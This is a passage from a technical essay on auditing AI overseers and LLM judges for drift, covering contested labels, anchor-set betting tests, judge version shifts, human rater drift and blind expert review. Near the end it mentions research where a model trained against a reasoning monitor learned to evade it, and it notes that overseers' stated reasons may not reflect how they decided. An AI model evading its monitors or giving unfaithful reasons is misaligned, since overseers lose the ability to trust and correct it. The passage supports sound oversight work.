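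For an audit of changing values, however, these weights have nearly the same drawback as exclusion. Suppose "acceptable" is the majority answer on half of the example's 900 items that have a majority, and the auditor knows the true vote shares. The 70/30 items are a fifth of the baseline but get only 5% of the weight. An overseer that votes like a random rater starts with an HCA of 1.00. Its score falls to 0.93 if it goes from 95/5 to 92/8 on the clear items, but only to 0.98 if it goes from 70/30 to 40/60 on the moderately divided items, although it then sides with the minority on 200 items. An auditor could instead weight items by how much harm a wrong verdict would do, but would have to choose the weights before seeing the results.

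### Sampling from the contested group

If the auditor can't review every contested item, they can keep a random sample of them. With three raters per item, the auditor might keep all 699 unanimous items and a quarter of the other 301. A new human rater would disagree with about 67 of the labels in the first group and about 25 of the 75 sampled from the second.

To estimate the overall mismatch rate, the auditor has to count each sampled item four times, because it represents four items in the baseline. The estimate is $(67 + 4 \times 25)/1{,}000$, or about 17%. Pooling the 774 items without this weighting would give 12%, and that figure would change if the auditor sampled a different fraction next year.

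*A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026) shows how large the error can be. To check an AI judge, four people scored 168 images, seven chosen from each combination of experimental condition and judge score. Some combinations were much more common than others in the full set. Without reweighting to account for this, the estimate of the judge's bias was off by more than 0.38 in one condition, on a scale where the four people's average scores ranged from 0.82 to 1.26. After reweighting, the judge scored images 0.067 lower than the four people did on average, and its bias did not differ significantly between conditions.

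*Reducing Human Effort to Validate LLM Relevance Judgements via Stratified Sampling* (Merlo, Marchesin and colleagues, 2026) proposes sampling from separate groups to reduce the human effort needed to check models that judge search results. A drift audit also needs a sample large enough to detect a change. With 75 contested items, a change would have to be about twice as large as with 301 to be equally easy to detect.

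### When most items have only one vote

All these methods require the auditor to know which items are contested, but many baselines have too few items with more than one vote for that. In *Auto-Features* (2026), a dataset about the features listed in car adverts, only 108 of the 1,301 tasks given to a language model had been done by two people. Their answers matched exactly in 52.5% of the comparisons. The other tasks may have been just as contentious, but each had only one vote, so a filter that removed only visible disagreements would keep them all.

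Items labelled by several people may also be unusual. In the accounting study, three analysts each labelled a separate set of roughly 3,000 items, and all three labelled another 161. They all agreed on 81 and split on 80. But the researchers had put every item on which the three models gave three different answers into this shared set, so the auditor can't assume that half of the dataset is contested. Dropping the 80 splits would have removed the best-documented hard items and kept thousands that only one analyst had labelled. The researchers instead asked two senior specialists to review every split, and excluded only two items that nobody could resolve.

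The replacement test by Omar and colleagues requires no sorting of items and no shared panel. However, it still needs several verdicts on each sampled item, and it can't detect errors that the model shares with the raters.

Language models could help find the contested items, since texts that divide models also tend to divide experts, but deleting whatever the models flag is risky. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) tested this on BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs for testing knowledge of grammar. A panel of three models found only 11% of the problem pairs that separate human judges had identified, and 71% of the pairs it flagged were sound. A single human judge found 47%, but 84% of the pairs that judge flagged were sound. Deleting the pairs the models flagged removes a biased selection of good items and leaves an easier test. In an audit, it would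 be safer to use disagreement between models to decide which items need more human votes, and to leave the overseer out of those models.

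## Has the overseer changed, or have people?

Stored labels stay the same, so if an overseer's mismatches with them rise by more than its noise can explain, the overseer has changed. If the auditor collects fresh labels instead, a rise could also mean that people have changed. The auditor can test for each change separately by keeping the other side's judgments fixed.

### Testing the overseer on a fixed set of items

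Li considers a company that uses a language-model judge to score its product's answers. When the average score falls, either the product has got worse or the judge has become stricter. To tell which, the company keeps an anchor set, a fixed set of human-labelled items that the judge rescores periodically. The product has no effect on these items, so only a change in the judge can change their scores.

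1. On the first day, the judge scores every anchor from 0 to 1. The company subtracts the human label from each score and averages the results to get the starting gap.
2. During monitoring, the judge scores one randomly chosen anchor for every five ordinary answers, and the company calculates the gap for that anchor.
3. The company places an imaginary bet, with a stake of 1, that the judge has become stricter. The stake grows when a new gap is below the starting gap and shrinks when it is above. Another bet is that the judge has become more lenient.
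4. The company raises an alarm if any stake reaches a threshold.

Let $y_i$ be the judge's new score, $h_i$ the human label, and $g_i = (y_i - h_i + 1)/2$ the gap rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If $g_0$ is the average rescaled gap on the first day, each new score multiplies the stake on "stricter" by

$$1 + \lambda_i\,(g_0 - g_i),$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the size of the bet, which the company sets using only earlier results.

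If the judge has not changed, the new gaps average $g_0$, so the bet is fair. Ville's inequality, a theorem from 1939, shows that a fair bet starting at 1 has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. Li's judge scored five qualities on one of the two datasets, which makes ten bets, so a threshold of 100 keeps the overall risk of a false alarm to at most 10%. This limit holds no matter how often the company checks or how long it continues.

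If the judge starts giving every answer 0.2 less than before, the rescaled gap falls by 0.1, and with $\lambda = 1$ each anchor multiplies the stake by 1.1. The stake passes 100 after 49 anchors, or about 245 ordinary answers. Real scores vary, so detection usually takes longer.

According to Li, companies commonly compare a recent average score with the starting average, repeating a standard test at the 5% level whenever a new score arrives. Each test adds another chance of a false alarm. In Li's simulated streams, where nothing had changed, this method gave a false alarm on 75% of streams with one dataset and 67% with the other. The betting method did so on 3% with both.

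### What the anchors detected

In one of two tests of real changes to a judge, Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which moved the average score for any quality by no more than 0.072. With 200 anchors, the method detected the change in all 60 simulated streams of chatbot answers, typically about 500 answers after it occurred, and in 50 of 60 streams from a dataset of summaries. With 50 anchors and a check only every 20 answers, it detected the change in four of 60 streams on each dataset.

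All 60 streams replay the same change with different random draws, so they show how reliably the method detects that change, not how well it would detect 60 different changes. Li's comparison with other methods lists the detection rate for chatbot answers as 97% instead of 100%, probably because two of the 60 alarms came before the change.

The other change was a stricter prompt that reserved the top score for flawless work. It also lowered the product's scores, so the company could receive two alarms and have to decide whether the judge or the product had changed. Li's rule attributes the drop to the judge if the anchor alarm comes first, or within a set number of answers after the product alarm. When that number was 300, the rule wrongly attributed the drop to the product in 10 of 120 streams of chatbot answers, and the number of errors rose to 29 when it was 50. The stricter prompt lowered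 the scores of summaries more, and with the 300-answer limit the rule was right in all 120 streams of summaries.

In half of those streams, the product had also got worse, and the rule still counted "judge" as the right answer. Li reasons that nobody can trust the product's scores until the company has checked the new judge. A company that dismissed the product alarm could miss a real fall in quality.

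Li's anchors are also pooled across topics, so a judge that changed only on questions about code might go unnoticed for a long time. Because the anchors are old items, they can't show how the judge handles new kinds of case. In *PromptOps*, Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) use "judge drift" for this problem, where a fixed judge agrees less with people because its users or their requests have changed. Detecting this drift requires new items with new human votes.

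### Why one label per item can be enough

Errors in the human labels do little harm to this kind of test. Averaged over the same anchors, the change in the gap is

$$(\bar y_{\text{new}} - \bar h) - (\bar y_{\text{old}} - \bar h) = \bar y_{\text{new}} - \bar y_{\text{old}},$$

and the labels cancel. Suppose the labels approve 110 of 200 anchors, while the overseer approved 120 at first and now approves 140. Its gap has gone from 5 percentage points to 15. If someone finds that ten of the "acceptable" labels were mistakes and corrects them, the gaps become 10 and 20 points, but the overseer has still moved by 10.

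Bad labels slow the test down because each check uses one random anchor, and labels that have little to do with the items make the gaps vary more from one anchor to the next. An auditor who only wants to detect change could replace the human labels with the overseer's own first-day scores. For a consistent overseer, every gap would then be close to zero until something changed, and the alarm would come sooner.

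So an auditor can tell that an overseer has changed without a distribution of votes, but a single label doesn't show whether many of the earlier raters would have given the new verdict. Suppose ten raters split 5–5 on an answer, and the auditor stored only one vote, "acceptable". The overseer's verdict was also "acceptable" at first but became "unacceptable" after an update. The table compares this item with one on which raters split 95/5, counting "acceptable" as 1 and "unacceptable" as 0.

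| | 50/50 item | 95/5 item |
|---|---|---|
| Stored label | acceptable | acceptable |
| Overseer's gap before the update | 0 | 0 |
| Overseer's gap after the update | −1 | −1 |
| Earlier raters who disagree with the old verdict | 50% | 5% |
| Earlier raters who disagree with the new verdict | 50% | 95% |

With one label per item, the auditor's records for the two items are identical. On the 50/50 item, the overseer has switched from agreeing with one half of the panel to agreeing with the other. If the auditor had happened to store one of the five "unacceptable" votes, the gap would have gone from 1 to 0, and the same update would have looked like a correction.

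### When a new version replaces an old one

An average gap can also hide changes in opposite directions. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three open-weight models score 348 machine learning research proposals. They used 48 of these as anchors, some with known flaws and some without. Only one of the three models became stricter in its newer version, although people often assume that newer judges are stricter.

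| | Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | Gemma 3 to 4 | Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in average score on anchors (standard deviations) | 0.31 more lenient | 0.30 stricter | 0.65 more lenient |
| Change on other proposals | 0.33 more lenient | 0.11 stricter | 0.45 more lenient |
| Share of the top 30% of proposals that changed | 37% | 39% | 59% |

Gemma's average on the other proposals changed so little that the true change could be zero. But the new version was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the third of proposals that human reviewers had rated lowest, and 0.43 more lenient on the third they had rated highest. An audit that compared only the averages would have missed most of these changes.

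The new Mistral gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote specific comments on each one, so a person who read a few of its reviews might not have noticed anything wrong.

Rerunning the same version also changed which proposals reached the top 30%. Switching versions increased this turnover by 12 percentage points for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral. Zhang and Yang also tested whether greater knowledge in the newer versions explained the changes in Qwen and Gemma. When they gave both versions the same background facts, the difference between the versions hardly shrank.

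They propose a test of about 200 judge calls before a new version goes into use, with three checks in this order:

1. If the new version gives more than half the items the same score, or barely separates sound items from flawed ones, withhold it.
2. If the two versions rank the items less similarly than two runs of either version do, rescore the old items with the new version, or keep the old version.
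3. If the order has held but the versions put more than 10% of items on opposite sides of the pass mark, calibrate, which means using the anchors to convert scores from one scale to the other.

Calibration can't correct a change in how the overseer ranks items, because two items that used to have the same score may now have different ones. For an overseer that only passes or fails items, the auditor can count reversals in each direction. If 40 verdicts in 1,000 went from pass to fail and none went the other way, the overseer has probably become stricter, and a change to its instructions might undo that. If 40 went each way, the pass rate is unchanged, but the overseer now passes a different set of items.

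Zhang and Yang set the thresholds by convention after seeing much of their data, then tried them on two other pairs of models. GPT-5.4 and its successor, GPT-5.5, disagreed about the pass mark on 12.5% of the anchors, enough to warrant calibration under the rule. On a larger set of proposals, they disagreed on 33%, and calibration reduced this to 19%. A pair of DeepSeek models also warranted calibration, but the researchers did not test that pair on the larger set.

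The rule does not always fit the paper's own conclusions. Zhang and Yang treat Qwen mainly as a case for calibration, but on the full set, the rankings from its two versions differed more than those from two runs of either version. Under the rule, that should trigger rescoring. The Gemma results also show that specially built anchors can exaggerate a change, so an auditor should include plenty of ordinary items.

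### When people rate the same words again

To find out whether people have changed, an auditor can have new raters judge old items. WordSim-353, a dataset published in 2002, contains 353 pairs of words whose similarity people rated from 0 to 10. In *Metrology for AI*, Welty, Paritosh and Aroyo (2019) repeated the ratings using the original guidelines, collecting 13 per pair from a total of 50 online workers.

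The old and new averages had a rank correlation of 0.87. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.59 both times, which by the Spearman–Brown formula implies a correlation of about 0.95 between the averages of two panels of 13 from the same pool. The two correlations are not exactly comparable, since one uses ranks, but the gap suggests that the panels differed by more than sampling error.

The changes varied widely between pairs. "King" and "cabbage" stayed at 0.23, and "situation" and "conclusion" went from 4.81 to 4.80, but "Arafat" and "peace" fell from 6.73 to 1.19. For "Maradona" and "football", the standard deviation of the ratings rose from 1.13 to 3.56, perhaps because many of the new raters didn't know who Maradona was. Many of the pairs that changed most included the name of a person or thing, while only one such pair ("Harvard" and "Yale") was among the 50 that changed least. An auditor could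 therefore expect labels on items about public figures or current events to go out of date first. *Data Quality Dimensions for Fair AI* (Quaresmini and Primiero, 2023) suggests giving labels a time limit, after which someone has to check them again.

Welty and colleagues also took the predictions of four older programs for measuring word similarity and compared them with the original ratings, the new ones, and those from a further rerun.

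| Program | Original ratings | First rerun | Second rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESA | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| TSA | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| CLEAR | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| CLEAR and TSA combined | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

An auditor who used only the newest ratings would have concluded that all four programs had become much worse, even though their predictions were identical each time. The programs kept the same ranking, so the ratings were more reliable for comparing programs than for tracking one program over time.

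Time is probably not the only cause. Scores fell almost as much between the two reruns as between the original and the first rerun. Raters in the second rerun also agreed less with one another (alpha 0.52), so some of the second drop may come from noisier ratings. The original raters and the online workers may also have differed in ways unrelated to the years between them.

### How school tests check their scorers

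The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests American school students, has a routine for this problem. Trained people score the students' written answers, and the results have to be comparable over many years. Current scorers therefore also score an anchor set of answers from an earlier test. The old scores don't determine the new ones, and NAEP compares the two sets.

According to the National Center for Education Statistics' *Reliability Statistics for Items Rescored for Current-Year Rater Consistency*, agreement between current and old scores should be within 8% of the agreement among the earlier scorers, or within 10% for questions with four to six possible scores. If two earlier scorers agreed on 90% of the answers to a simple question, current scorers should match the old scores on at least about 82%. This rule measures drift relative to how much the earlier scorers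 disagreed, and an audit of an AI overseer could do the same. The margin is fixed, so it doesn't grow when scorers disagree more.

In 2020, scorers judged 1,000 answers, written in 2012, to each of three reading questions for nine-year-olds. NCES's *Score Range and Percentage of Exact Agreement for the Constructed-Response Items* gives exact agreement of 77%, 93% and 83%, with kappas of 0.66, 0.86 and 0.69. All three kappas are above NCES's minimum of 0.6 for questions with four to six possible scores.

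Agreement alone doesn't show whether scorers have become stricter, so NAEP also compares the average old and new scores. NCES's *t statistics* describes a test that supervisors could run at different points during scoring. If the difference was more than 1.5 standard errors, scorers had to stop until the trainer and supervisor had agreed what to do. They usually discussed answers with the scorers or retrained them. NCES estimates that this threshold flags about 15% of questions where nothing is wrong, and repeated checks would raise that figure. But a false alarm usually leads only to discussion or retraining, which does much less harm than publishing a false trend in children's reading.

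NAEP uses the old scores as the standard and holds current scorers to them, whether or not the old scores were better. When it changes the scoring procedure, it doesn't compare scoring across years. For example, NCES doesn't report agreement across years for the 2008 arts test because the scoring procedures had changed. An auditor whose company has rewritten its safety policy should likewise start a new baseline for the items the rewrite affects.

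### Rereading old biopsies

Medicine offers a less controlled example. Pathologists give prostate cancers a Gleason score based on how abnormal the tissue looks under a microscope. Between 2002 and 2004, Albertsen and colleagues (2005) had a specialist reread 1,858 American biopsies from 1990–1992. *Low‐risk prostate lesions*, a later review, reports that the specialist raised the scores of 171 (38%) of the 454 biopsies originally scored 6.

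The tissue was the same, so the readings had changed. But the earlier readings came from an unknown number of pathologists whose training the review could not specify, and the later ones came from a single specialist, whose expertise may explain part of the difference. The review found only four studies of how pathologists' diagnoses of such cases have changed over time, and rated two at high risk of bias.

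The 38% figure probably also includes some regression to the mean, because it starts from biopsies with a particular old score. *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) examines this problem in educational testing, where organisers often select old answers by score so that every score is well represented. It shows that selecting answers this way can make unchanged raters look stricter or more lenient, or hide a real change.

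Suppose an auditor has 1,000 answers with one stored verdict each. On 800 of them, 90% of raters would say "acceptable", and on the other 200, 10% would. On average, the stored verdict is "acceptable" for 740 answers and "unacceptable" for 260. The auditor takes 100 answers with each verdict and gives them to new raters who have the same standards as the original ones.

| First verdict | Answers chosen | New verdicts of "acceptable" |
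|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 100 | 88 |
| Unacceptable | 100 | 35 |
| Total | 200 | 123 |

Approval seems to have risen from 50% to 61%, though nobody has changed. The apparent rise occurs because many of the rejected answers were generally acceptable but had gone to an unusually strict or careless rater.

To solve this, the auditor needs two old votes on at least some items. The auditor then checks how often a second old rater accepted the answers that the first one rejected. In this example, it would be 35% of the time, the same as for the new raters, so there is no sign of drift. In Donoghue and Sgammato's simulations, only comparisons of this kind worked reliably. They point out that the same problem arises when people compare human scores with a machine's, or an old scoring program with its replacement. An auditor can avoid it by rescoring every old item or a purely random sample.

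### Comparing old and new on both sides

An auditor who has old and new verdicts from both the raters and the overseer on the same items can compare each set of the overseer's verdicts with each set of the raters' verdicts. Researchers do not seem to have published such a comparison for an AI overseer, so the table uses invented numbers. At the start, the overseer matches the raters on 85% of items. In the rows where the overseer or the raters change their standards, each change reverses a random fifth of their verdicts. In the last row, the raters switch to the overseer's side on 7% of items.

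| What happened | Old overseer, old raters | New overseer, old raters | Old overseer, new raters | New overseer, new raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 85% | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Only the overseer changed | 85% | 71% | 85% | 71% |
| Only people changed | 85% | 85% | 71% | 71% |
| Both changed on the same items | 85% | 71% | 71% | 85% |
| Both changed on unrelated items | 85% | 71% | 71% | 63% |
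| People moved towards the overseer | 85% | 85% | 92% | 92% |

A simple audit against stored labels gives only the first two figures in each row. It can detect a change in the overseer but not one in people. A check against fresh raters, like Netflix's weekly one, gives only the last figure. It would miss a change that the overseer and the raters shared, because agreement would still be 85%.

An overseer can change many verdicts and still agree with the raters equally often, so the auditor should also compare the old overseer directly with the new one, and the old raters with the new ones. People change some verdicts within weeks for no lasting reason, so the auditor can conclude that standards have changed only if the old and new panels differ by more than the raters within each panel do.

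The panels should also be the same size, because smaller panels more often record the less popular answer as the majority label. On items that split raters 70/30, an overseer that always gave the more popular answer would match 90% of the labels from a panel of ten but only 78% of those from a panel of three. If the auditor used a smaller panel the second time, the results would look as if people had changed.

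If the company has rewritten its instructions since the first panel, half the new raters could work from the old text and half from the new. A difference between the two halves would come from the instructions, while a difference between the old panel and the new raters using the old text would have some other cause.

If the overseer and people have both changed their verdicts on the same items, the table doesn't show why. Developers may have retrained the overseer on recent human verdicts. The world may have changed, as it had for "Arafat" and "peace". Or people may have picked up the new verdicts from the overseer or other AI systems, as participants did in the experiments by Schroeder and colleagues and by Glickman and Sharot. Hiding the overseer's verdicts during an audit prevents direct copying, but it can't remove the influence of months of using AI at work.

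The last row of the table would be a warning sign. If new raters agree with the old overseer more than the old raters did, people have moved towards its verdicts. They may have been right to, because its verdicts may reflect things that the first panel missed. But the rise in agreement wouldn't be independent evidence that the overseer is good. The auditor could look for AI influence by asking raters how much they use such systems and comparing heavy users with light users, though the two groups may differ in other ways. The auditor could also include some items of a kind that the overseer has never judged. If people's verdicts had moved only on the kinds of item it handles, its influence would be a more likely explanation than a general change in standards.

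Keeping the old overseer running also lets an auditor check people's judgments on new items. Trapani, Bridgeman and Breyer (2014), in *Using Automated Scoring as a Trend Score*, evaluated this idea with e-rater, a program that scores essays for the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school. They concluded that monitoring the differences between e-rater's scores and people's over time helps keep the meaning of the scores consistent. A growing difference could still come from the essays, for instance if candidates learned to write in a style that e-rater overrated, so the auditor would need to have some old essays rescored before blaming the human scorers. Companies whose host has withdrawn the old version would have to rely on their stored verdicts, which cover only the old items.

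## When the overseer departs from earlier raters, is it worse or better?

An audit can show that an overseer has changed while people have not, without showing whether the change was an improvement. Past opinions are a good standard only if they were right, or if the overseer's job is to represent them.

Suppose that every item has one correct answer out of two. The majority labels are correct on a share $a$ of the items, the overseer is correct on a share $b$, and their mistakes are independent. They differ whenever exactly one of them is wrong:

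$$P(\text{mismatch}) = a(1-b) + b(1-a).$$

Swapping $a$ and $b$ doesn't change how often the overseer and the labels differ. If the labels are 95% accurate and the overseer 90%, they differ on 14% of items, and the overseer is right in 32% of those cases. If the overseer is 95% accurate and the labels 90%, they also differ on 14%, but the overseer is right in 68% of those cases. Storing every vote doesn't settle which is right. A 9–1 split can show that the overseer sided with one rater against nine, but the nine may have overlooked something.

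### When the answer key was wrong

Some departures from a human standard have been improvements. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, gave AI agents 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, most of which would take a world expert about a day or less. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, solved 49. Several of these answers seemed wrong at first, but the researchers checked with the physicists who had supplied the problems and found subtle errors in the original solutions. Astra's answers were right once the physicists corrected them. Astra was solving problems, not judging another system's work, but an audit against the original solutions would have counted these correct answers as mismatches.

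For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), Ansari, Sun and colleagues had physicists review apparent errors by GPT-5.6 Sol on six physics tests. On the three tests drawn from public sources, the model was at fault in only four of 152 cases. The rest came from faulty questions, wrong reference answers or bad grading. One grading program gave no credit for $P/(3\sqrt{6})$ because the answer key had $\sqrt{6}P/18$, which is the same quantity.

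Physicists can settle such disputes because they already agree on what makes an answer right. Anyone who doubts the answer key can redo the calculation, and the key's author can find the faulty step. Chandra and colleagues also asked for answers that were easy to verify and hard to guess, so a corrected solution was unlikely to match Astra's by chance.

Even physics questions can have more than one good answer. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) dropped a question about metal fatigue because its answer key assumed ten million loading cycles, when one million was an equally standard choice. And no calculation can show which research problems are interesting. Chandra and colleagues write that physicists are far from a consensus on this, and that current agents don't seem to share physicists' taste. If an overseer ranked problems by how interesting they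 were and disagreed with the physicists, the physicists couldn't check its ranking the way they checked Astra's answers. The same difficulty arises in judging whether a blunt answer to a grieving user is acceptable.

### Error, legitimate difference or both?

How much weight a departure deserves depends partly on why the earlier raters disagreed. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, Santosh and Plank, 2025) argues that developers should preserve differences between people's judgments as an end in itself (the "Selbstzweck" of the title). It cites an analysis of two collections of preferences between AI answers. Raters disagreed on more than 30% of the examples, and pure error accounted for fewer than a quarter of those disagreements. In one example, one answer said a language model would not need a body to be sentient, and the other called it an open question. Two raters preferred different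 answers, and neither had obviously made a mistake.

In the older practice, raters resolve disagreement by discussing their reasons and agreeing on one label, and any label they abandon counts as an error. There are good reasons for this too. People contradict themselves, and even screened raters get some very clear items wrong. A content filter also has to block an answer or let it through, however divided people are. Xu and colleagues accept that some systems must reach a single decision, and suggest following courts, which issue one ruling but record the dissenting opinions.

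In *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation*, Gruber, Alber and colleagues (2025) argue that the same set of votes can contain both error and legitimate difference, while most research treats all of the variation as one or the other. They also point out that researchers reason in a circle by taking disagreement as evidence that a task is subjective, then using that subjectivity to justify treating the disagreement as legitimate. An auditor who has only the votes can't tell whether a disagreement is legitimate.

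### Asking raters to judge their own reasons

In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) collected raters' reasons for their labels to try to separate error from legitimate difference. Four raters (linguistics students and one of the researchers) labelled 500 items from ChaosNLI, the sentence-inference dataset with 100 votes per item. They could give each item several labels, each with a one-sentence explanation, and produced 1,933 label-explanation pairs.

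At least a month later, the same raters reviewed all the label-explanation pairs, including their own, with raters' names removed, and judged whether each explanation made sense for its label. A label counted as an error if every rater who had given it now rejected their own explanation. Of the 878 labels (counting each label once per item), 749 passed, so about 15% counted as errors.

Agreement, measured with Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.35 at first. It rose to 0.50 when the researchers kept only the pairs that their own authors still accepted, and to 0.69 when they kept only those that most of the other raters accepted. Part of the second rise is automatic, since removing what other raters reject makes the remaining labels more alike. The average number of labels per item fell from 1.76 to 1.50 after the first check and 1.28 after the second, so some variation remained.

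The two checks can also conflict. One text said that a newspaper price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents, and the raters had to judge the claim that preprints can cost as much as $5. One rater called this a contradiction because the text said cents. That rater later rejected the explanation, which made the label an error by the study's definition, but two of the other three raters judged the explanation valid. The rater may have noticed a slip or been persuaded by another rater's explanation.

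The researchers then tested how well different methods could find the errors. Each method ranked all 878 labels from most to least suspect.

| Method | Errors among the 100 most suspect labels |
|---|---|
| Random order | about 15 |
| Fewest votes from ChaosNLI's 100 crowdworkers | 35 |
| Fewest votes from the study's four raters | 42 |
| GPT-4's assessment of the explanations | 46 |
| Fewest approvals from the other three raters | 47 |

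Of the 100 labels with the least support from crowdworkers, only 35 were errors, so unpopularity is weak evidence of a mistake. Counting the four other raters' labels found 42 errors, and having those raters read the explanations found five more. Most of the advantage over the crowdworkers therefore came from using these particular raters. Even after they read the explanations, over half the labels they found most suspect were valid by the study's definition. GPT-4, now long out of date, did nearly as well as the raters, so a current model might help an auditor decide which verdicts to check first.

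*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzes the same data and shows how much the results depend on the definition of error. When any departure from the consensus counted as an error, errors depended more on the item than on the rater, with standard deviations of 0.74 for items and 0.30 for raters in the statistical model. When only labels that the raters themselves later rejected counted as errors, the figures were 0.05 for items and 1.19 for raters.

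Chew and colleagues conclude that the disagreement mostly reflects stable differences between people. They call this evidence rather than proof, because raters who agree may share a bad shortcut and raters who disagree may differ in expertise. With only four raters, the second result could also mean that some were more willing than others to admit a mistake.

### Expert review of the departures

Since votes can't show which side is right, an auditor could have experts review the items on which the overseer disagrees most with the panel. The physics tests show that this can expose many bad labels. But reviewing only the items where they disagree biases the audit in the overseer's favour.

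Suppose a baseline has 1,000 items with two possible answers. The labels are wrong on 60 items and the overseer is wrong on 80, including 20 that both get wrong. The overseer and the labels differ on 100 items. Experts review these and find 40 bad labels and 60 mistakes by the overseer. Correcting those 40 labels raises the overseer's score from 90% to 94%, but its true accuracy is 92%. The 20 shared mistakes still count as correct because nobody reviewed the items where the overseer and the labels agreed.

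On four of their six tests, Ansari and colleagues reviewed only questions on which every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol had been marked wrong, so they could have missed wrong reference answers where the model had given the same wrong answer. An auditor should also review a random sample of agreements. In the example, a sample of 200 of the 900 agreements would contain about four shared mistakes, enough to reveal the problem but too few to measure it precisely.

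The departures that contradict the most raters aren't always the most harmful. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) notes that errors between neighbouring categories usually do less damage than larger ones, so an auditor should also consider the possible harm. An item about a dangerous drug dose that split raters 6–4 may deserve an expert's time more than one about tone on which they were unanimous.

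### Comparing reasons without knowing whose they are

Reasons help reviewers most when they expose a specific mistake, such as a misread sentence or an overlooked rule. But even experts can struggle to agree on where an argument fails. Yeadon and colleagues studied 237 AI-written solutions to physics questions. Physicists and a pair of AI models separately checked 174 of them. They agreed on whether the final answer was right in 95.6% of cases, and on whether the reasoning contained an error in 79.3%. When both named the first faulty step, they chose the same one only 51.4% of the time.

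An overseer's stated reason may also have little to do with how it reached its verdict. A sound reason still supports the verdict, but the auditor can't assume the overseer will apply it to the next item.

Reviewers should not know which verdict came from the earlier raters, because they may assume that it is correct. Yeadon and colleagues tested this with seven AI models as reviewers. When told that a solution's wrong final answer was known to be correct, the models reported an error 66 percentage points less often than when given the true answer, and 39 points less often than when given no answer. When told that a wrong answer was correct, they reported errors in sound solutions 58 points more often. In 83% of these new reports, they blamed a step in the middle of the reasoning instead of just objecting to the conclusion. The effect may be smaller in people, but it would matter to any auditor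 who used AI to screen departures.

A blind review of an overseer's departures could follow these steps:

1. The auditor mixes the most important departures with a random sample of agreements.
2. Reviewers who have seen neither the old verdicts nor the overseer's judge each item on their own.
3. They then read the best available reason for each possible answer, in random order, with no sign of who gave which answer. They may revise their judgment, and the auditor keeps both versions.
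4. They mark every answer that they find defensible, since a forced choice would hide cases in which both are.
5. The auditor reveals the sources and records whether the overseer was wrong, the earlier raters were wrong, both had a defensible answer, or the question was unclear.

The auditor may need to rewrite the reasons in a common style, because AI-written prose can be easy to recognise. If the original raters left no reasons, someone else will have to argue for their verdict, perhaps on grounds the raters would not have given.

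Blind review is better at finding factual mistakes than at settling differences in values. Suppose ten reviewers fully understand an answer and the company's policy, but split 6–4 on whether the answer is too harsh. Their votes give the auditor more evidence of the disagreement but don't settle it. Someone with authority over the policy has to choose a rule, and the auditor can then check whether the overseer follows it.

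### When most raters are wrong

A larger panel gives a more stable majority, but not always a more accurate one. If each rater independently has a 60% chance of being right about an item with two possible answers, the majority of a three-rater panel is right 65% of the time, and the majority of a 101-rater panel 98% of the time. But if the item misleads raters so that each has only a 40% chance of being right, those figures fall to 35% and 2%, and the larger panel almost always gives the auditor the same wrong label.

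Expertise reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test written by experts, and found that 16 of the reference answers were incorrect or physically impossible. An overseer that matched every reference answer would have been wrong on those 16. For tasks with checkable answers, an auditor should therefore include some items whose answers come from a calculation, an experiment or a later outcome instead of a vote.

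### When developers train on the baseline

A baseline stops being an independent check if developers use it to train the overseer. High agreement may then mean that the overseer has memorised the labels. For example, it could match all 1,000 labels in a baseline, including 60 that are wrong, and be no better at judging new items.

Labels that reviewers have found to be wrong can help detect whether an overseer has memorised the baseline. If it has, it will repeat these labels, whereas an overseer that judges well should depart from many of them. But an overseer could also repeat them because it shares the raters' mistaken beliefs, so repeating them doesn't prove memorisation. Weber-Genzel and colleagues looked for a similar problem by checking whether GPT-4's scores simply followed ChaosNLI's vote counts. They found a correlation of 0.42 and concluded that GPT-4 was not relying on those votes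 alone.

Developers can also overfit to a baseline without training on it directly. Suppose they write ten versions of an overseer's instructions, all 85% accurate, and test each on the same 300 items. If the versions make mistakes on different items, the best score will be about 88% on average, just by luck. Developers who keep that version and report its score will seem to have improved the overseer. The same happens more slowly if they adjust the instructions after every audit.

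There is little direct evidence on how quickly a baseline of human verdicts loses its value. The closest evidence is research, cited by Yeadon and colleagues, in which training a model against a monitor of its reasoning produced reasoning that evaded the monitor. The developers trained the monitored model, not the overseer, but the check similarly became less informative once it was part of the training.

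Keeping a baseline secret is also difficult. Chandra and colleagues asked contributors not to publish their solutions in the near future, but some had used AI tools to solve the problems, so the researchers couldn't rule out leaks. One solution appeared in print soon after the tests.

Before any training, a developer could split the baseline at random, use one part freely and give the other to an auditor who reports only occasional overall results. If the overseer's agreement with the raters rises on the developer's part but not on the auditor's, the overseer has probably memorised labels or adapted to those items. If agreement rises on both, the overseer has learned to predict these raters better, including any mistakes they tend to share.

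If a developer reviews only the cases where the overseer departs from earlier raters, and changes the label whenever reviewers side with the overseer, the baseline will gradually move towards the overseer's verdicts. The auditor should keep the original votes and record each correction separately, with its date and the reviewers' reasons.
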